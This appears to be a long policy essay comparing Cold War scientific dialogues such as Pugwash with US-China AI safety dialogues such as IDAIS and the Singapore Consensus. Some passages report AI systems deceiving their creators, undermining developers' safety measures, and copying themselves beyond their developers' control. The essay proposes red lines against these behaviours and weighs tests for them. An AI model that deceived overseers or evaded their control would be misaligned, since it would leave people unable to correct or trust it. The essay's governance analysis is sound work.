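The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security policy with each other. Pugwash scientists worked on several problems, including the nuclear test ban of 1963. The best evidence that one group of experts persuaded another concerns missile defence.

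Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Many American scientists came to think they were dangerous, even though they sound purely defensive. First, ABMs could drive an arms race. If a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival builds a system that can stop half of the incoming warheads, the cheapest way to restore the old threat is to build another 1,000. Second, ABMs could tempt each side to attack first in a crisis. A system too weak to stop a full attack might cope with the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit, so each side would be safer if it struck first.

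American experts had worked out the argument against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) before they presented it to the Soviets. Pugwash helped to spread the argument but did not originate it. Emanuel Adler, a political scientist who wrote about the case in 1992, emphasises that the ideas behind nuclear arms control came from a community of experts inside the United States and spread abroad from there.

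According to the physicist Frank von Hippel in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists put the argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit ABMs. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical that January. By the end of the year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he had become more sympathetic, and two American scientists who saw him before and after credited those meetings with the change. The argument would have seemed strange to many of his colleagues too, because Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, and so would not have worried much about giving themselves a reason to do so.

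Much of the persuasion took place in smaller groups. At a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960, participants proposed a separate US–Soviet study group on arms control. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until it ended in 1975. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) calls Pugwash and the study group an epistemic community, but finds that the Pugwash conferences were too large to be effective without smaller meetings alongside them.

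Soviet scientists could have read the argument for a limit in American journals, but that version was based on American interests. In a small meeting, an American could explain why a limit would be good for the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again a few months later. The Soviet scientists had also come to know these Americans well enough to believe they were sincere.

The next step was to convince the Soviet leadership. Von Hippel names two senior scientists who helped do this: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* traces the connections between scientists like these and the small group of leaders who decided on arms control, including Leonid Brezhnev and his prime minister. Some scientists knew members of this group personally, and others had superiors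 who did.

The Soviet government was also watching the meetings for its own purposes. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on anti-ballistic missiles, while a military official in the same delegation argued against them. Political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent who, Evangelista suggests, could have reported directly to the top leaders.

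Under the 1972 treaty, each country could defend only two sites, its capital and one field of missile launchers. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Several people involved thought the scientists had made the difference. In a draft report to the Academy's leadership in September 1972, Millionshchikov listed the treaty among six agreements that he believed came from Pugwash proposals, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. In the 1980s, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists about missile defence. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms control advisers*, the committee recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists that such defences were futile and would set off an arms race. The letter is better evidence because its writers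 were on the side that changed its mind and had less reason to credit the Americans, but they were recalling discussions from more than ten years earlier.

There is hardly any record of scientists appealing directly to Soviet leaders. Soviet policymaking was secretive, which may explain why, so the missing record is only weak evidence against the story. Soviet officials did begin to use the American argument for limiting ABMs, but they could have learned it from American officials or used it because it made the negotiations easier.

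The Soviet leaders also had other motives. They wanted some kind of arms control agreement with the United States, and by the early 1970s they may have concluded that their own ABM systems did not work. If so, they gave up very little, and the scientists only supplied a respectable reason. Evangelista thinks many people in the Soviet system were still optimistic about the technology. If he is right, the leaders believed they were giving up something valuable, and their decision is hard to explain without the argument that the scientists brought home. The surviving evidence doesn't settle which account is true.

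Pugwash very probably changed the minds of some important Soviet scientists and probably made the Soviet leadership more familiar with their argument. It may then have helped persuade the leaders to make a decision they already had other reasons to make. Conditions were unusually favourable, because one side had an argument the other had barely considered and few other ways to convey it. Chinese and American computer scientists, by contrast, read the same papers and often trained at the same universities, so a dialogue on AI adds less to what they already know.

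### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS is the closest equivalent to Pugwash in AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened its first meeting in October 2023. Bengio, of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. The meeting's stated aims were to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for further cooperation against the worst outcomes. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, provides the staff.

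Many participants attend more than one meeting. According to the organisers' list, 11 people, including the four conveners, signed all of the first three statements. Other participants came from government, companies and international organisations. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined at the second meeting. The signatories of the third statement included former Irish president Mary Robinson, a researcher from the American AI company Anthropic and an official of Singapore's technology regulator.

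The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to keep uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

*Beijing, March 2024.* The second statement was much more specific. The scientists asked for a ban on developing AI systems that cross certain red lines. Under their proposal, developers would not be allowed to build systems that can

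- copy or improve themselves autonomously;
- seek power;
- deceive their creators;
- enable people to build weapons of mass destruction; or
- conduct cyberattacks.

The next day, they presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to IDAIS, the officials were enthusiastic. But organisers are likely to describe a polite reception this way, and IDAIS does not name the officials or report any commitments from them.

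At the third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to how governments could enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. First, national safety authorities would agree on emergency plans, and an international body would make sure every country had minimum measures in place, such as registering advanced models. Second, once a system's abilities passed an early-warning threshold set short of the red lines, its developers would have to give their own government a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the system is safe. Third, governments and philanthropists would pay for research on verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims about its AI systems. The signatories were willing to see countries that broke the rules lose access to markets.

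The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception and loss of control. The participants discussed cases in which existing AI systems had undermined their developers' safety measures. In their statement, they asked governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They wanted the red lines to be global and verifiable, and they called for an international body to coordinate standards and for research into systems that are safe by design. They again took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

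In early July 2026, IDAIS's website still listed Shanghai as the latest meeting. A private meeting may have taken place since then.

By Haas's criteria, the participants clearly share values and a policy aim, and they broadly agree about what might go wrong. They share fewer standards for judging evidence. Cold War physicists could calculate how many cheap decoys would defeat an interceptor, and a Soviet physicist could check the calculation. A sceptic cannot do an equivalent calculation to check whether a future AI system will escape control, and the Venice signatories themselves wrote that the necessary science did not yet exist. The Shanghai group relied more on recorded cases of AI behaviour, which researchers in other countries can try to reproduce.

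### A safety institute for China

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) provides the best evidence that ideas from these meetings reached official institutions. The study, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. CnAISDA's founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up.

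Many of the people behind the association had taken part in IDAIS, including Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet and signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed the first three IDAIS statements. Fu Ying announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article.

Chinese concern about AI risk is older than IDAIS. A government advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms in 2021, including that AI should always remain under human control. Zeng and other Chinese experts signed a short international statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting. At Bletchley that November, Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes, and Singer and colleagues think this made the Chinese experts want one of their own. At a conference in Beijing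 in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after the American physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, raised it.

In July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system of oversight to keep AI safe. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) took this as a sign that concern was spreading from China's technical elite to its top policy circles. The party did not say which risks it meant. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. But a provincial official, writing about the decision in the People's Daily, also called for research on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

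The document that CnAISDA shared in Paris is more closely linked to IDAIS. It contains, in nearly the same words, the Venice signatories' requests for further scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. It also mentions catastrophic and existential risks. The Chinese version differs slightly in that it contains a request for early warnings about dangerous systems but no word for "thresholds", which would commit someone to defining a level at which action begins.

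The wording is similar because institutes led by Xue and Yao hosted the launch, and both men had signed the Venice statement. The similarity therefore shows that they carried the idea from an unofficial meeting into a body with government support, but not that they persuaded an official who had previously disagreed. The Paris document omits the Venice proposals for safety cases and an international body with penalties, and it makes the United Nations the main forum for governing AI.

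CnAISDA is also modest. At the time of the study, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test AI models, although some of its member organisations did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses them. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing supported it mainly to have a seat in international discussions.

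They still see signs of wider influence. In April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and included calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. These measures resemble what the scientists had been asking for, but the Politburo has many sources of advice, and an emergency response system is a common reaction to any new hazard.

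The study has close ties to the scientists it describes. The president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published it, signed the Venice statement. Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote it, later contributed to the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research whose steering committee includes Xue and Yao. These ties provided access to good sources, and perhaps encouraged some sympathy for the scientists' view of their own importance. Even by the study's account, Chinese experts would probably have wanted a safety institute after Bletchley if IDAIS had never met. IDAIS gave them some of the language for it and more practice in working with foreign colleagues.

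### The Singapore Consensus

A government can also bring the experts together itself. Singapore hosted a scientific exchange on AI safety in April 2025, which produced the first Singapore Consensus, and a second in May 2026. The report was revised in July 2026 as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and officials from British, Japanese, Korean and EU bodies, all of whom contributed as individuals.

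The 14-member steering committee includes all four founders of IDAIS, along with Xue, Tegmark and other IDAIS participants. But its document differs from what IDAIS produced. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document", and it proposes neither a ban nor an international body with penalties. The contributors argue that rivals can share most safety research with little competitive disadvantage, outside areas of sensitive intellectual property.

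The 2025 version divided research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, with ten principles for managing them. Two of the principles are that people should be able to interrupt an agent and trace what it did.

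This narrower aim makes it easier for a company or a government laboratory to take part. A Huawei engineer and a British official can agree that researchers need better tests for AI systems that notice when someone is testing them, without agreeing on whether to stop building such systems. The advantage over IDAIS is that people who could carry out the recommendations helped to write them. But the report leaves the hardest questions to others, and its contributors say that better methods will achieve little unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

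### Getting governments to notice a danger

Joint statements can also help without changing any expert's mind, by getting officials to pay more attention to an issue, which Ruhl calls raising its salience. He considers this the strongest of his seven theories of change and the least discussed in published work, though he also says he has not tried to rank all seven.

Ruhl argues that officials respond to what is urgent, and a technology that may become dangerous in five years rarely is. Scientists have time to look further ahead, and an eminent scientist can often get a hearing from a senior official. A dialogue reaches both governments directly, so fewer intermediaries can simplify or distort their warnings. Direct access matters more in China, where foreign charities cannot easily fund policy research or lobby. Ruhl also expects that if one delegation keeps arriving with long research reports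 and the other has nothing to show, the second will start its own research to avoid embarrassment.

A joint warning is also more credible than one from a single side. If only American scientists asked China to slow down, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a trick. When Yao has signed the same text, they can ask him why, and they know and trust him. American officials can do the same with Russell.

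The evidence from IDAIS is suggestive at best. The Oxford statement appeared just before the Bletchley summit, where 29 participants, including China, the United States and the European Union, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. But Britain had made major risks the summit's theme well before the scientists met. General warnings have added less since then, because governments already know that many experts are worried.

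Governments do not necessarily give priority to worries about AI safety. Before one session at the international AI meetings of summer 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Drawing attention to the risks can also have an unwanted effect, since a minister who hears that AI may soon surpass human intelligence might decide that his country should build it first.

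### Objections

*The participants were selected because they agree.* Several signatories of the IDAIS statements had warned about extreme risks before they attended, so their consensus gives an outsider little evidence of what experts in general believe. Ruhl himself warns that dialogues could promote the loudest part of a field. Pugwash is more impressive because some Soviet delegates changed their minds, even though their government influenced who joined the delegation and expected them to promote its foreign policy.

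Supporters can reply that IDAIS participants mainly want to show governments that concern about AI crosses borders, rather than to convert sceptics. For that purpose, they need respected people from both sides who are willing to sign. This is a fair reply about salience, but it does little to support the claim that dialogue makes experts converge. To test that claim, organisers would have to invite more doubters and record their views before and after the dialogue.

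*Experts who agree about a risk can still disagree about what to do.* Fu Ying and Bengio both signed the Beijing and Venice statements. In her article announcing CnAISDA, Fu argued that open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, have safety advantages because outsiders can find their faults. She was arguing directly against Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models in this way could lead to catastrophe. Her position also suits China's AI industry, which includes many of the leading open-source developers.

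Governments can also agree on a policy without sharing the scientists' reasons for it. This is what happened with ABMs if Soviet leaders accepted limits because they thought the systems were useless. Singer and colleagues hope that countries will similarly adopt AI safety measures because the measures serve their own interests. They point to 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that signed domestic safety commitments modelled on an international set. This approach can work when a measure is useful to a country whatever its rival does. It is less promising for a restriction that neither country would want to accept alone, such as a halt to a certain kind of research.

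*Attendance can discredit participants at home.* An official in the Reagan administration described Pugwash figures as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". The American and Soviet foreign policy establishments both tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs", according to Physics Today's review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*. Soviet delegates had to be especially careful, because they could lose their place at the conferences if they departed too openly from the official line, but Western scientists would have no reason to trust them if they never did.

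AI experts have grounds for similar caution. The United States has restricted exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA whose leaders signed IDAIS statements. Members of Congress have also proposed limits on joint AI research with China. Chinese officials may come to regard AI safety as a foreign idea. Ruhl recommends that organisers keep their governments informed, include American conservatives as well as liberals, and present dangers as questions for both sides to consider. These steps should reduce suspicion, but they may also make delegates look more like agents of their governments. Most of the evidence of damage to reputations comes from the Cold War, and even then Pugwash scientists kept their access to Soviet leaders.

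General statements like the Beijing red lines are not binding, and no government has adopted the red lines as law. Supporters can point to the Chinese developer Zhipu AI as evidence that companies sometimes follow their leaders' signatures. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join a voluntary international pledge to set risk thresholds for its models. But ByteDance did not join, even though its head of research had signed the same statement.

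The subject of the Shanghai meeting is more awkward for supporters. In Beijing, the scientists had asked for a ban on AI systems that can deceive their creators. Sixteen months later, many of the same people reported that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' control. Companies had kept building more capable models, and the scientists could only repeat their request in more detail.

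## Solving a narrow problem before governments negotiate

The IDAIS statements ask governments to accept sweeping limits on AI. Other Track Two dialogues aim for smaller results that officials can use immediately, such as a definition, a technical fix or a page of draft text. Founders Pledge reports that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, has helped the two sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy" and planned to publish a glossary in instalments.

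### Diplomatic subsidy

Ruhl calls this kind of help diplomatic subsidy, a name that comes from a theory of lobbying. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and labour. This "legislative subsidy" lets a small office get more done. Founders Pledge quotes their claim that "lobbying operates on the legislator's budget line, not on his or her utility function", meaning that it changes what legislators can do with their time and staff, not what they want.

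Ruhl applies the same idea to diplomats. He adds that domestic politics sometimes rules out official talks with a rival, but that outside experts can still work through the details. Some practitioners value this work so highly that they regard the official negotiation afterwards as "administrative details".

But a better draft from a Track Two dialogue only helps officials whose government already wants an agreement.

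### The seismic detectors and the test ban

The work of Pugwash scientists on a nuclear test ban is a prominent example of diplomatic subsidy. Governments that sign such a ban want to know whether the others are cheating. The first evidence of an underground test is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to tell tests from earthquakes. According to the National Academies, the experts proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 manned posts on land and ten ships. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports their estimate that, with enough stations, they could identify and locate at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton disturbances.

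Further research made the problem look harder. In 1959, as Pierce Corden recounts, experts began to worry that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The United States therefore insisted on placing seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders saw inspectors as potential spies. In a joint statement of April 1962, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962), the United States and Britain complained that Soviet negotiators had rejected international inspection inside their country.

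That September, scientists at the tenth Pugwash conference, in London, discussed a way round the refusal. Governments would place unmanned stations, each containing a sealed "black box" of recording equipment, in areas with many earthquakes. The Federation of American Scientists explained in March 1963 that an international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and data collection. The Americans had been asking for people on the spot as well as reliable data from close to a tremor, and a sealed box could provide the data without anyone being there.

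The idea reached both heads of government within weeks. Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* records President Kennedy and his advisers discussing a message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that mentioned automatic stations. One adviser asked whether Khrushchev had mentioned them before, and Kennedy brought up Pugwash. In his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy replied that the Pugwash conference had produced "interesting suggestions" and that automatic stations might make agreement easier. But his scientists thought they would need many more than the two or three Khrushchev had in mind.

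By December, the Soviet Union was offering three unmanned stations. A British minister told Parliament that such stations could help detect tremors and, to some degree, identify them, but that some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962). Kennedy suggested to Khrushchev that stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan could reduce the number on Soviet soil. He also wanted American or international observers to visit the Soviet stations periodically with portable seismometers, which would have brought back some of the foreign access that unmanned stations were supposed to avoid.

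Khrushchev and Kennedy disagreed about whose idea it was. Khrushchev had called it a British proposal that the United States accepted. Kennedy replied that he had heard it was a Soviet proposal that some American scientists had discussed. An idea with no clear owner may be easier for both sides to accept, but in this case the confusion also led Khrushchev to mistake the signatures of private scientists for American policy. If Kennedy's information was correct, Moscow may have used the conference to test reactions to its own proposal, and the scientists contributed less to the solution than the usual account suggests.

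Officials took up the proposal in January 1963. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* shows that the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 existing seismic stations and agreed to send their data to an international centre. The American negotiator presented suggestions for automatic stations in the United States.

The talks then stalled over the number of inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the Soviet Union would accept three a year, as it had offered between 1959 and 1961. The United States had earlier asked for 10 to 12 and was now holding at seven. The Federation of American Scientists mentioned reports that the United States might go lower if the other means of verification were "foolproof".

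The boxes could have made each inspection more likely to find a secret test. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a secret test. Inspectors who visited three sites at random would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, rising to 35 per cent with seven visits. If the boxes showed that ten of the tremors were earthquakes, three visits would have a 30 per cent chance, almost as high as seven visits without the boxes. Better instruments could therefore narrow the gap between the two positions, but each government would still have to decide what chance of catching a cheat was high enough and how much foreign access was too much.

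In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a full ban and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits underground tests, so verifying it did not require the boxes. Over the next 30 years, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests.

Two senior American officials nevertheless thought that Pugwash had helped. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, called its discussions "very important to me" in his efforts to achieve a test ban, although he was writing to support its nomination for the Nobel Peace Prize. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, is a more independent witness because he was not a Pugwash scientist himself. He thought the black boxes were a breakthrough because they showed the Soviet side "loosening" its demands. This sign that Moscow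 was willing to bargain may have kept the talks going until the governments settled for less. The letters and minutes show that the idea was taken seriously, but not that the treaty depended on it.

### Broad and narrow agendas

With a narrow agenda, organisers can choose delegates who know the problem, and everyone can tell whether they have solved it. Officials can also use the answer without settling larger disputes, such as the one over Taiwan. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority, with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon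 secrets.

The disadvantage of a narrow dialogue is that delegates have nothing to trade. If a measure mostly benefits one country, the other will want something in return, which a group of seismologists or software engineers cannot offer. In a broader dialogue, such as the one on the digital economy, delegates could at least discuss trading a concession on chips for one on AI safety. Broad meetings also help participants find out which problems are worth solving. But they often end in general appeals, because all the participants have to accept a text that covers every topic.

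Ruhl suggests that a dialogue may have to go through stages. In the US–China nuclear talks organised by Pacific Forum, the experts first had to agree on what basic terms meant, and for a long time they mostly explained their countries' positions to each other. A funder who demands a technical solution after one meeting will probably be disappointed. Starting with a broad agenda and narrowing it later seems sensible, but it requires several years of funding and a convener willing to drop popular topics.

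Narrow talks fail when the technical problem is not the real obstacle. From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the verification rules of two agreements that limited underground nuclear explosions. Van der Vink and Paine describe how American opponents of a full test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring and treated them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification. Better seismometers would not have satisfied these opponents, because they wanted to continue testing.

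Organisers can look for this problem in advance by asking officials on each side what they would do if the technical question were solved. If they cannot name anything, the obstacle is probably political. The technical work may still be useful later. In 1985, after the Soviet Union had gained a new leader who wanted to end testing, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told von Hippel that his government would now let foreigners set up seismometers around its main test site.

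### Choosing topics for AI dialogues

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in what American and Chinese institutions have already written about AI. It draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers that introduced new models. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what officials and companies told people at home.

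Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if they also found important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

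| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave |
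| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The American half of this comparison is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the analysis relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that some American interests, such as influence over international standards, are likely to last.

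They also warn that a dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where the governments already agree. If both already want AI to be reliable, delegates achieve very little by agreeing that it should be. Subjects with moderate overlap look more promising because they contain specific differences to work on. Both countries want developers to test models before release, for example, but they have tested for different things. A safety benchmark from a Chinese state-linked think tank listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. Experts from the two countries could try to write one definition that covers both concerns.

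Siddiqui and colleagues would leave tests of capabilities that affect national security to official talks, and standards for reliable products to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. They suggest that Track Two dialogues take up newer ideas that officials have not yet settled, such as registering models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and using AI systems to test other AI systems.

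Bucknall and colleagues approached the choice from the other direction and asked what could go wrong if rivals worked together. They considered four dangers:

- joint research might advance harmful AI capabilities in general;
- it might help the rival more than one's own country;
- it might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure;
- a partner might do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

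Bucknall and colleagues applied this list to four areas of work and found verification and shared protocols less difficult than evaluations and shared infrastructure. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. This need not improve the system. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its chips and security, and a partner who helped design the checking tools could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

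Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules for reporting one. They mostly contain what both sides already know, so there is less to leak. Governments may still try to write rules that favour their own companies. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a partner can use the same computers and software for other purposes.

Neither study tested an actual dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess how beneficial cooperation would be in each area, and their ratings are expert judgements. The studies are also not fully independent of each other or of IDAIS. Saad Siddiqui is a lead author of both and works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Yoshua Bengio, a convener of IDAIS, co-wrote the study of technical cooperation. IDAIS had already called for research on verification in its Venice statement. Siddiqui and Bengio know what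 delegates can realistically discuss, but they are also partly assessing their own agenda.

### What a technical dialogue can leak

The main objection to technical talks is that experts will reveal something their governments want to keep secret. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how capable a country's systems already are, against its government's wishes.

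A delegate who explains an unpublished training method contributes to proliferation, even if she says nothing about her company's models. If she instead mentions that her company has started testing a model for hacking skills, nobody learns how to build such a model, but her listeners may conclude that it is good at hacking.

A rival could use such information to attack a weakness, or act more boldly because it is less afraid of the other country's capabilities. The effect on an AI race is less clear. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

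Organisers who hope to correct false beliefs about a rival face a difficulty here, because a country's level of capability is exactly what its rival may have misjudged. They cannot keep all such information out of the room and also expect governments to leave with better estimates. Guest and Williams therefore object only to disclosure that a government has not approved. They list topics that experts can discuss usefully with public information:

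- how developers carry out audits and risk assessments;
- what countries have learned from regulating AI, for instance whether one regulator works better than several;
- which risks need an international agreement, and what it would mean to comply with a red line;
- how to keep dangerous models away from third countries that might misuse them, while sharing the benefits of AI;
- how a catastrophic accident could happen;
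- safety methods that add little to a system's usefulness, such as detecting unusual behaviour or preventing failures when several AI systems interact.

Discussing even these topics can reveal sensitive information. If a company suddenly tightens its precautions, a listener may infer that it has built something more powerful. A detailed account of how it protects its model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) could help a thief. Delegates can avoid such details, but they may then have less to teach each other. Guest and Williams also leave out espionage against people who travel to the meetings, which a careful agenda does not prevent.

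Supporters can reply that American and Chinese researchers share much technical knowledge anyway. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers from these two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair, and that this includes work on AI safety. The reply is weaker for staff of leading AI companies, who know about unreleased models and are the people organisers most want to invite.

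### Two topics compared

Suppose the organisers of a dialogue have to choose between two kinds of test for AI systems. One measures whether a system could evade human control, for example by copying itself to a server that its developer does not run. The other measures whether a system could carry out a cyberattack.

| | Tests for evading control | Tests for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Neither government gains from a system it cannot control | Both fear criminals with such systems, but each may want the capability for itself |
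| Leakage | Moderate: the methods could help someone build more independent AI systems | High: the methods could show a rival how to get better attacks from its own models |
| Feasibility | Researchers have published methods, and each laboratory can test its own models | Realistic tests may require secret knowledge of networks and defences |

The difference in leakage comes from how testers work. To find out what a model can do at its best, they may have to give it special instructions or extra training. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks and which some developers later built into their systems. A method that brings out a model's hacking skills for a test can also bring them out for an attack. Guest and Williams find it harder to imagine a country using a rival's tests of whether models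 evade control to attack that rival.

These tests are therefore the better choice for Track Two, but their advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. A system may have to break into a server before it can copy itself there, so hacking and self-replication require some of the same skills. Guest and Williams also accept that research on whether models can replicate themselves may help developers build better AI agents for any purpose. Shared interest is uncertain too, since Siddiqui and colleagues found much more discussion of self-replication and loss of oversight in American documents than in Chinese ones.

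Delegates could reduce the leakage by writing only a test protocol. It might specify the simulated computer network, the number of attempts a system gets, the amount of extra training testers may give it, and the results that count as a warning. Laboratories in each country could then test their own models and keep the scores private. Cyberattack tests are better suited to official talks, where governments can decide what to reveal.

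Before starting, the organisers would still need to ask what each government would do if a model failed the test. If neither would delay the model's release, both governments could learn about the danger through a shared protocol but would be no more likely to act on it.

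## Military AI

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, guide drones and advise commanders, and a fault in one of these systems could start a fight that neither government wanted. If a drone mistakes a foreign patrol aircraft for an attacker and shoots it down, the other country sees a deliberate attack and may retaliate before anyone has found the fault. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides such a crisis into four phases: a machine fails or someone takes a provocative decision, the weapon acts, it does harm, and the injured state responds. Governments can try to prevent the first phase with rules on testing and use. They can also prepare for the last, for example by agreeing on how to explain an accident quickly.

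American and Chinese experts have worked on both tasks in two series of Track Two meetings. Brookings and Tsinghua run one, and INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) run the other.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold regular talks on AI and national security. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, explained his reasons in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). An AI system had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, and the two countries hardly communicated on the subject. Meserole also believed that the main nuclear norms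 had begun between the two superpowers and then spread to other states, and he hoped norms for military AI would develop the same way.

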